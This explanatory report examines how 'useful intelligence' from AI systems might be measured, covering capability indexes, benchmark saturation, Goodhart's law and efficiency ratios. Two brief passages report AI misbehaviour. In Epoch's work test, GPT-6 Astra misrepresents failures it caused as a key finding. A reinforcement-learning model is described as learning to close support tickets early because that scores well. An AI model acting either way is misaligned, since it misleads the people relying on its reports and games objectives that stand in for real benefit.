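# Can "useful intelligence produced" be measured, and what goes wrong if it is optimized?

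## What would "useful intelligence produced" be a quantity of?

AI companies and some researchers call the valuable work that AI systems do "useful intelligence". They treat it as something a data centre produces, as a power station produces electricity, and they propose to produce more of it. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), by the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, recommends that businesses judge their AI spending by "Useful Intelligence per Dollar". Two weeks later, in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar wrote that the company would judge its own progress partly by how much useful work its technology makes possible. Microsoft's *The yield imperative* (September 2026) applies the chip-making term "yield", which refers to the usable chips a factory gets from each silicon wafer, to useful intelligence.

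Two papers make similar proposals. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues) calls for the United States to maximize a national total modelled on GDP. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) proposes economic return per joule as an objective for improving models and chips.

These proposals differ in what they measure. NVIDIA's *AI Factories Are Redefining Data Centers* says that intelligence is the main product of an AI factory and "is measured by AI token throughput", meaning how much text the machines process. Friar argues that customers do not buy tokens for their own sake and that the measure should be successful outcomes. A company could process a great deal of text while producing few of those outcomes.

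### Four things under one name

Much of the confusion clears up if one separates inputs, capability, completed work and benefit.

Inputs are the resources an AI system uses up. The most familiar is the token, a fragment of text that a language model reads or writes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) splits "unbelievable" into three tokens, "un", "believ" and "able". Microsoft puts a token at roughly three-quarters of a word. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, so every token takes some computing, and companies commonly charge by the token. Engineers measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation such as an addition, and energy in joules.

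Tokens are hard to classify, because an engineer running the chips sees them as output, while for someone who wants a contract reviewed they are closer to an input. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also seems to see them as an input. Arab News' *Economies must turn AI tokens into growth, says Microsoft CEO* quotes him calling tokens a new commodity that every economy has to translate into growth.

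Capability is what a model can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. The glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that capabilities hold "in specific conditions". Those conditions can include the software around the model. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public tasks of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark after changes to how this software retained earlier reasoning and managed context. The same model wrote one-sixth as many tokens after the changes. A score therefore belongs to a model together with its surrounding software, and a model can score higher while using fewer tokens.

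In pretraining, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training, a model learns patterns from an enormous body of data, mostly by predicting text. Developers then refine it, often with reinforcement learning, in which people or software score the model's attempts and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. If developers use a measure of useful work as the score, the measure helps to shape the model as well as describe it.

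Completed work means tasks that somebody actually gave the system and that it completed to a standard. Friar advises businesses to choose one workflow and define "done" for it, such as a customer's issue resolved, a code change that passes its tests, or a contract reviewed accurately and on time. Benefit is what the work was worth to anyone.

Foreign aid uses the same distinction. OECD's *Managing for sustainable development results* defines results as outputs, outcomes or impacts, and lists money, staff and materials separately as inputs. Doubling a vaccination programme's budget would increase an input, but the aid agency would have no result to report until someone received a vaccine.

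### A support desk

The four can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company uses an AI system to answer customer support tickets and receives 10,000 tickets in a month. The system reads and writes 400 million tokens, or 40,000 per ticket. Its model scores 90% on a benchmark of customer-service questions. The system closes 7,000 tickets. A week later, 5,500 of those are still closed, and customers have come back with the same problem on the other 1,500.

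The company then installs a second version, which writes much longer reasoning before each reply. It uses twice as many tokens, and nothing else changes.

| What the company counts | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Input: tokens read and written | 400 million | 800 million |
| Capability: benchmark score | 90% | 90% |
| Completed work: tickets closed | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Evidence of benefit: tickets still closed after a week | 5,500 | 5,500 |

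The support desk now produces twice as much intelligence if intelligence is measured by token throughput, but its customers have gained nothing. Each lasting resolution now takes about 145,000 tokens, up from about 73,000. If the company pays by the token, its bill has doubled.

The 90% score is also a poor basis for predicting 9,000 successes on 10,000 tickets. Benchmark questions are usually complete and have a known answer, whereas a real customer may leave out the order number or describe the wrong fault.

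Even the last row of the table doesn't measure benefit. Some of the 5,500 customers may have given up and bought from a competitor. Among those the system did help, one may have recovered $500 from a mistaken charge and another may have learned where to find a button, but the company recorded each case as one closed ticket.

Zeinali and colleagues measured something close to the second version. They ran the same model on one H100, a widely used AI chip, and then on eight. The eight chips used 3.24 times the energy and produced nearly the same net dollar value. They finished 22% sooner, which some users would pay for, but they did not produce more or better work.

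Token counts are still useful. Harder questions tend to call for more reasoning, so a person who uses many tokens may well be doing more demanding things. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) relies on this link. It counts reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working towards an answer, and finds that among subscribers to one paid plan, a heavy user (at the 95th percentile) uses seven times as many as the median user. The problem is what OpenAI calls this count. The same document calls it "thinking capabilities". OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) describes a sevenfold gap in "thinking power", which the company equates with computing power. Fortune (2026) quotes Friar as writing that frontier users consume "seven times the amount of intelligence" of the average user. An input was thus relabelled as a capability and then as an output, although nobody had measured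 what the heavy users got done.

OpenAI calls its measure an imperfect proxy. It also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. That is evidence about benefit, but the workers reported it themselves, and people with more to gain from AI may use more of it. The German technology site heise online, in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, objected that one cannot infer an effect on productivity from OpenAI's figures, let alone a causal one. That objection seems right for the token counts alone.

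### Stock and flow

Economists distinguish a stock, which exists at a moment, from a flow, which accrues over a period. A factory's machinery is a stock and its monthly production of cars is a flow. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) treats trained models as a stock of "model capital" and training as investment that adds to it. Inference, running a trained model to get answers, is the production that this capital makes possible.

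Capability is a stock. A model that nobody runs keeps its benchmark score but produces nothing. If only 5,000 tickets reached the support desk next month, the same model would still score 90%, but at the same success rate it would produce 2,750 lasting resolutions instead of 5,500. "Useful intelligence produced" has to be a flow, so no set of benchmark scores can measure it.

Microsoft offers a formula for getting from one to the other: Capability × Deployment Velocity × Utilization = Useful Yield. Multiplying the terms makes sense, since an excellent model on idle chips yields nothing. But the formula has no separate term for whether anyone wanted the work, so chips that spend all day on the support desk's unnecessary reasoning count as fully utilized. Microsoft does acknowledge, outside the formula, that tokens and intelligence "are not the finish line".

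A simple way to put usefulness back in is to write, for a given period,

useful output = *N* × *p* × *v*

where *N* is the number of tasks people gave the system, *p* is the share it completed to the required standard, and *v* is the average worth of a completed task, over and above what would have happened without the system. For the support desk *N* is 10,000 and *p* is 0.55 by the stricter standard. Nobody knows *v*. Capability enters mainly through *p*, though not in a fixed way: when a model improves, people may bring it harder problems, and its success rate can fall while its usefulness grows.

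An industry's apparent growth can depend on what is counted. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that in 2024 and 2025, US spending on AI computing grew by roughly 144% a year, physical computing capacity by about 213%, and their index of quality-adjusted AI production by more than 2,000%. The index grew so much faster because the price of tokens from a model of given benchmark performance was falling rapidly, so each dollar bought far more output of the same quality. This figure therefore depends on benchmark scores, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between those scores and economic usefulness is uncertain. They describe their result as growth in productive capacity, which may or may not lead to proportional gains for people. Their index has no term corresponding to *v* in the formula above.

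### Useful to whom, and compared with what

When an AI closes a customer support ticket, the result can be worth different amounts to different people. The company saves on wages and the AI supplier sells tokens, but a support worker may lose shifts. The customer may get a working product, or just a polite message while the product stays broken. If the customer then gives up, the company may still record a success. A total of "useful" work therefore depends on whose gains it includes and whether it subtracts the losses.

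It also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the company's old help page and human staff would have resolved 4,000 of the same 10,000 tickets for good. The AI system then added 1,500 lasting resolutions, not 5,500. If the old arrangement would have resolved 6,000, the AI system made service worse, even if it saved money. Researchers can test for this with what Bengio and colleagues call an uplift study, which compares how people perform a task with access to an AI system and with a relevant baseline, such as ordinary internet access.

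Zeinali and colleagues show how much the baseline can matter. They ran the AI model GLM 5.2 on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations, taken from the GDPval benchmark. A second AI model compared each result with an expert's version without being told which was which. If GLM 5.2 won or tied, they credited it with the expert's hours multiplied by the median wage in that occupation. If it lost, they credited it with nothing. They deducted the cost of running it in either case.

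GLM 5.2 was compared first with experts who had worked alone and then with experts who had used AI. In the second comparison, the model's net value per joule was 70% lower, and the expert time it saved per joule was 65% lower. The model, its answers and its energy use were the same in both comparisons. The results fell because the assisted experts had spent about 23% less time, which left less time to save, and the model matched or beat their work only about half as often.

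Both baselines are valid. The first shows what the model does in place of an unaided professional, and the second shows what it adds where professionals already have AI. But as more professionals use AI, a measure based on the unaided expert will count gains that people already had.

### What a measure would need

In the international vocabulary of measurement, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains, a quantity must have a magnitude that can be expressed as "a number and a reference". The reference may be a unit, such as the joule, or a measurement procedure. Tickets have a unit, and so do tokens, although the token is a less consistent unit because models with different vocabularies can divide the same sentence differently. "Useful intelligence" does not yet have an agreed unit or measurement procedure.

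Some quantities can only be ranked. JCGM's entry on *ordinal quantity* gives the example of Rockwell hardness, which engineers can use to rank steel samples. Differences and ratios between such values have no physical meaning, and the values cannot be added. If benchmark performance is like hardness, it makes sense to speak of "seven times the tokens" but not of "seven times the intelligence".

A total also needs a way to add unlike tasks, such as counting each task once, or weighting it by its price or by the hours a person would have needed. These choices give different answers even for a single model. In the experiment with GLM 5.2, personal care and service work, such as preparing travel itineraries, ranked first by share of tasks completed to standard, while architecture and engineering ranked first by net dollar value per task. Which ranking is more correct depends on what the total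 is for. The measure should also state its baseline, for the reasons above.

The last requirement, resistance to gaming, is probably the hardest to meet. Closed tickets are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the company cares about, which is solving customers' problems. A proxy can work tolerably well while people only observe it, but proxies tend to lose their meaning when they become targets that people try to raise. This is known as Goodhart's law. Suppose that managers at the support desk earn a bonus for closures. They could have the system close every ticket after one reply, and closures might rise from 7,000 to 9,500 with no more problems solved. If the bonus moved to tickets still closed after a week, they could make tickets harder to reopen.

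Reinforcement learning can produce the same result without a scheming manager. A model rewarded for closing tickets may learn to close them early because that scores well. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of failure as goal misspecification, in which the objective developers specify is an imperfect proxy for the goal they intended.

A number can also serve as a cap, which reverses the incentive. A company close to a legal limit on some measure of capability would gain from a low reading, even if its system were no weaker.

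## Can a model's capability be put on a single scale?

No single benchmark can rank AI models for long. Early language models score close to zero on hard benchmarks and recent ones score close to 100% on easy ones, so each benchmark separates only the models in between. Several groups have therefore built capability indexes, which combine results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The research organization Epoch AI publishes one of the best documented, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and helped to write.

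### How the index works

The method borrows from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The formula that connects them is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The expected score rises with capability along an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%.

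The slope determines how steep the S is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index. As a model's capability goes from 145 to 150, its expected score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, rises from 48% to 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, it rises only from 49% to 59%.

Capability, difficulty and slope can't be observed directly, so a computer searches for the values that together best reproduce all the known scores. This allows comparisons between models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models link their tests. Suppose an older model scored 50% on an easy test and a newer one scored 50% on a hard test. Those two scores can't be compared on their own, but a third model took both tests and scored 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes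 are 0.1, the formula places the third model 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 20 points harder, and the newer model is 20 points more capable than the older one.

Real data contain many such links, and they never agree perfectly. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the index. The current index gives a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, where the curve is steep enough to be informative. Epoch does not use a model's release date or the computing that went into it, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

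### What a point means

The formula uses only the gap between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave its predictions unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose where zero falls on the scale, as well as how big a point is. Epoch did both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, which makes a point one-twentieth of the distance between those two models. Because the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call a model at 160 twice as capable as one at 80.

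On Epoch AI's index, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that every benchmark follows the same kind of S-curve. One could stretch the top half of the scale, bend each benchmark's curve to match, and reproduce the same benchmark scores just as well. That would change the spacing between models but keep their order. The index therefore orders models much as the Rockwell scale orders materials by hardness, and the spacing comes from the assumption about the curves.

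The index's points are easier to interpret when compared with other measures. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that a model should complete half the time.

Progress on this scale has been fast. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. Models without such reasoning had been gaining 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 held the top position for roughly a year, while the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months.

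The date of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. Another Epoch analysis places it in April 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, and estimates that the pace rose by 90%. Ho and colleagues had found almost the same break. However, when they tested their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average.

### How much one number explains

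Models that do well on one benchmark usually do better than other models on the rest, and without that pattern a single score per model would be of little use. Ho and colleagues compared the scores their formula predicts with the actual ones. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² was 0.81, meaning the formula accounted for about 81% of the variation. On those with more than 25 scores, it was 0.71. The researchers had fitted the formula to these same scores, so the figures are probably somewhat too high, but they do point to a strong common factor.

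Part of that factor is progress over time. A model from 2026 is better than one from 2023 at nearly everything, because developers have used more computing power and better methods. Almost any two benchmarks will therefore agree when the models compared span several years. That agreement is less useful to a customer choosing between two models released in the same month.

The formula's prediction errors also follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which requires interpreting images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch, who found that two factors explain most of the variation in scores. The first is roughly what the index measures. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", is a combination of strong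 coding with weak vision and mathematics.

Epoch publishes separate scores for some fields, and these can reverse models' overall ranking. In Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trails it 164 to 167 in software engineering. In mathematics, Astra scores 170, a record at the time.

A two-point lead is also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166. Epoch recalculates every score when new data arrive, so close models can change places. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in an earlier dataset, but GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1 in a later one.

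People fit the scale worse than models do. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern. Whichever test the index treats as harder, it will misplace either most people or many models.

### Saturated and faulty tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish them. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. The leading models had all scored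 between 88% and 93% since 2024, so close that their order could be due to chance, and companies stopped reporting the results.

Scores on newer tests have also risen close to the maximum within months. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark, in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 then scored 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's score as 98%. Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 38.3%.

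The S-curve flattens near the top, so large gains in capability barely change the score. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model needs about 0.4 of an index point to go from 50% to 52%, but more than 14 points to go from 98% to 99.9%. The best models gain about that much in a year, so a few errors in the answer key can hide a year of progress.

Epoch's remedy is to add harder benchmarks and keep the old ones. MMLU can still help rank the models of 2023, newer tests rank later models, and models tested on both link the two sets of scores. The link is weakest at the top of the scale. Most models fail nearly all of a new benchmark, so their scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this leads their method to overestimate how hard such benchmarks are. The index could also no longer separate the best models if they all reached 98% on every available test.

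The statistics also cannot correct for a bad test. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's latest reviews graded one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and that Epoch could not reach a verdict on four others because too little information about them had been published. Developers can also tune a model to particular tests, which raises its index score more than its general ability.

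### Epoch's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch's staff tested six leading models on 11 tasks from their own work, which is less tidy than most benchmarks. The tasks included designing a graphic and drafting a short research article, and the staff graded the results by the standards they apply to employees.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A manager would have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision, so the score doesn't mean that they could do 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

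The next round, in November, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied for first on the ECI, but Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead on this work.

The tasks come from one employer and lean towards research and design, so the gap is weak evidence about which model is better in general. But nobody could have predicted the gap from the two models' index scores.

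The work test has a selection problem of its own. Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average score could stay at 65% while AI takes over more of the job.

### A definition that covers every task

All these results depend on which tasks somebody selected. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to avoid selecting any. Their 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence* defines the intelligence of an agent π as

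Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could generate. An agent is any rule for choosing actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of noughts and crosses or a simulated stock market. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. In words, an agent's intelligence is its success across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

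Nobody can calculate this number exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. Its definition also depends on the choice of a reference machine, which fixes the programming language used to measure program length. This choice can change the weights greatly, although theorists often treat it as harmless because the shortest program's length in two languages differs by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter between them. The weights are powers of two, so an interpreter of only 20 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

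Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice of reference machine can overturn the whole ranking. For any rule a computer can follow, even "always press the left button", some reference machine gives the most weight to an environment that treats the agent normally as long as it follows the rule and gives it no further reward once it deviates. With a suitable choice of such a machine, an agent that always presses left scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. An agent that is optimal on one machine can also score close to the minimum on another.

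Such a machine is contrived, and a researcher would be unlikely to pick it by accident, but the definition doesn't rule it out. Researchers have to judge separately which languages are reasonable, and that amounts to judging which tasks matter.

### Who chooses the weights

Practical indices contain the same kind of choice. The weight of each subject in Epoch's index depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes, how many cover that subject, and how well they separate models; Epoch does not set it by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. They also think their collection is probably biased towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. A different collection would give different scores. The third-party notes *Epoch AI* describe an internal Anthropic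 version of the index that adds hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

Using pretraining loss as the scale would avoid having to choose benchmarks, but somebody would still have to choose the text for the model to predict.

The research firm SemiAnalysis openly chooses which fields its GDPx benchmark covers (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). It includes 11 fields where it expects the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on GDPx, but Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering, so a buyer who cared mainly about code might rank the models differently.

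Changing the weights given to different tasks can reverse the ranking of two models. In an invented example, a company wants one AI model for both fixing code and answering support tickets, and tests two candidates.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Code fixes completed | 90% | 70% |
| Support tickets resolved | 60% | 85% |
| Overall score if code counts for 70% | 81% | 74.5% |
| Overall score if code counts for 40% | 72% | 79% |

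Model A beats Model B only if code carries more than five-ninths of the weight. Equal weights would favour Model B, but they are as much a choice as any others. This company can base the weights on its own workload. If 70% of its tasks are code fixes and each task matters equally, Model A is the better purchase. A company that handles mostly support tickets would do better with Model B. An index for everyone has no single workload to draw on, so its makers have to decide whose tasks to represent.

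Some models rank in the same order under any weights. If Model A also resolved 90% of the tickets, it would score higher however the company weighted the two tasks. When two models are released several years apart, one is often better on every test, so an index can rank them with some confidence. Among the leading models of a single month, usually no model is best on every test, so their order depends much more on the choice of tests.

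## What does capability per FLOP, per watt or per dollar measure?

An index score leaves out the resources used to train or run a model. A ratio measure relates capability to one of these resources, such as computing, energy or money. Some researchers fix a level of performance and track how much of the resource a model needs to reach it. Others divide a score by the amount used.

Dividing a capability score by the resources used makes the ranking depend on where the score's zero is set, which is arbitrary in Epoch's index. Suppose Model A scores 160 after 2 units of training compute and Model B scores 120 after 1.6 units. A has 80 points per unit and B has 75. If the zero is moved by adding 100 to every score, A has 130 points per unit and B has 137.5, so B leads. Comparing the resources needed to reach a fixed capability level avoids this problem, since it only requires a judgement that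 two models are equally capable.

### Compute for a fixed level

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, fixed the capability level at the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, training a classifier to that accuracy took 44 times fewer operations, so the number of operations needed had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical rate of improvement in chips, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

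Language models are harder to treat this way because each new one tends to use both more compute and better software, which here includes training data as well as algorithms. Ho and colleagues used their capability scores and estimates of training compute to estimate how much of the improvement in leading models came from compute and how much from software. They found that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Researchers multiply this software gain by the physical compute to get "effective compute". If a developer triples its training compute in a year when software improves sixfold, its effective compute grows 18-fold.

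The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates whose error ranges run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, and gives a best guess of 10 times, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, especially for training after pretraining, and the statistical models assume that all laboratories have equally good software at any one date.

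*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, arrives at a much higher figure. For each capability level, it tracks the models that reached the level with the least training compute so far. Such a rate can include savings available only to later developers. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, for about 3% of its training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute needed to train BERT first.

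The gain from an idea can also depend on how much compute a developer has. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Some of the measured progress in software may therefore come from using more compute on ideas that developers already had.

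Work on "capability density" uses a model's size as the input, comparing its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) with the number a reference model would need to perform as well. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) notes that GPT-OSS-120B has 120 billion parameters but uses at most 20 billion of them for any one token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the number used per token largely determines the energy and time per answer. The model's capability density could differ severalfold depending on which count is used.

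### The price of a fixed score

Customers pay for running a model, so they care more about the price of a given level of performance than about training compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token. It then estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025, using the models that offered the best value at each date.

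The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the estimate was 4.7, but with only 13 data points the 90% interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the price may have risen. Prices in the highest band of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest.

Prices can fall without any technical gain if suppliers accept lower margins. To reduce this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which face stiffer competition because any company can host them. After also removing the fall in hardware costs, they attributed about a threefold annual improvement to algorithms.

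Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks grew by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. This can happen even as prices fall. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a new record takes a hundred times as many tokens, the record costs ten times as much. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast at constant cost. A company can therefore cut its bill sharply if it is satisfied with last year's performance, but may pay more each year if it always wants the best model.

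### Accuracy per watt

Saad-Falcon and colleagues wanted to know how many everyday questions people could answer on their own computers instead of sending them to a data centre. They defined intelligence per watt as

intelligence per watt = mean accuracy / mean power draw

A watt is one joule per second, so a chip's power is the rate at which it uses energy while working. Dividing accuracy by power is more meaningful than dividing an index score by power because accuracy has a real zero, although that zero is specific to one set of questions.

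The researchers tested more than 20 local models, each using at most 20 billion parameters per token, on eight types of chip. The roughly one million queries were mostly real ChatGPT prompts and reasoning problems, each a single question with no follow-up. For chat, an AI judge marked an answer correct if it was at least as good as one from a much larger model.

For 88.7% of the queries, at least one of the 20 or more local models got the answer right. To reach that rate, a user would need all of the models and a perfect way of choosing between them. The best single model answered about 71% correctly. Even with the best model for each query, the success rate was above 93% in creative subjects and the humanities but about 60% in architecture and engineering.

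Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips. In the published results, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, a factor of 3.1. Dividing each accuracy by its intelligence per watt gives a power draw of about 293 W in 2023 and 171 W in 2025, a 1.7-fold reduction. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so it can add at most another factor of 1.4 on these queries. Any larger gain would have to come from using less power, even if models kept improving on harder problems.

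In a blog post about the study, Saad-Falcon and colleagues call accuracy "an imperfect proxy" for capability, but they want intelligence per watt to be a "north star" for designers of models and chips. They left longer jobs, such as using software tools or working through long documents, out of the main study. They note that local models can trail the leading ones by up to 45 percentage points on such work. The study's power readings may be off by 10–15%. In the paper, they add that efficient local models could raise total energy use if people left them running all the time.

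### Many weak copies

A small model that is 60% accurate at 20 W scores 3 percentage points per watt, while a large model that is 90% accurate at 700 W scores about 0.13. The small model is therefore about 23 times better by this measure. The power used by the large model could run 35 copies of the small one.

If both models can answer all the questions, the 35 copies may be more efficient. But suppose the large model solves 900 of 1,000 tasks and the small one solves 600 of those 900. The copies could finish the 600 quickly and still leave the other 300 undone. Repeated attempts help only on tasks where the small model sometimes succeeds. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one correct answer, but someone still has to identify it.

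Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this point to AI research. Standard growth models treat research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform a leading AI researcher. Tadepalli instead separates capability, here the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the output per unit of compute on those tasks. Humans do the remaining tasks, and they limit total output however many copies of the AI are running. The most that research can then produce is

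maximum output = *L* × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where *L* is what the human researchers would produce alone, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is how easily progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, unlimited copies of an AI that can do 60% of the tasks raise output at most about 10-fold. At 90% the limit is about 370-fold.

Capability alone isn't enough either, because a fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more and more tasks. In Tadepalli's simulations, AI research kept accelerating without more chips or people in 49% of runs. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in that result, more than all the other inputs combined. The wide disagreement over compute efficiency therefore affects forecasts of AI progress as well as decisions about which model to buy.

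### Watts leave out time

A chip that draws little power but takes a long time can use more energy than one that draws more power but finishes quickly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also report accuracy per joule, which is accuracy divided by the energy used per query. Their additional test on tasks in a computer terminal shows how much this can matter. They ran the model MiniMax-M2.5 on eight H100 data-centre chips and a compressed version of it on an Apple M4 Max, a chip for personal computers.

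| | Eight H100 chips | Apple M4 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39.7% | 37.5% |
| Power | 1,151 W | 295 W |
| Time per task | 2.0 seconds | 22.3 seconds |
| Energy per task | 2,300 J | 6,580 J |
| Energy per solved task | about 5,800 J | about 17,500 J |

The Apple chip is 3.7 times better per watt, but the data-centre chips are 3.0 times better per joule. According to the paper, relative rankings hold across its efficiency measures, but here they reverse. Watts are the right denominator for a laptop that might overheat, and joules are the right one for an electricity bill or a national energy budget.

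The choice between watts and joules also changes how much of the progress is attributed to chips and how much to models. In the study's comparison over time, models contributed more than chips to the gain in accuracy per watt. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold, with chips contributing a factor of 5.9 and models about 3. Chips accounted for more of the gain per joule because newer chips were faster and also drew less power.

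Most of the study's comparisons also run one query at a time on each chip. That is realistic for a personal computer, but a data centre can process many users' queries together. Giving an NVIDIA B200, a newer data-centre chip, 64 queries at once raised its accuracy per joule 11- to 20-fold.

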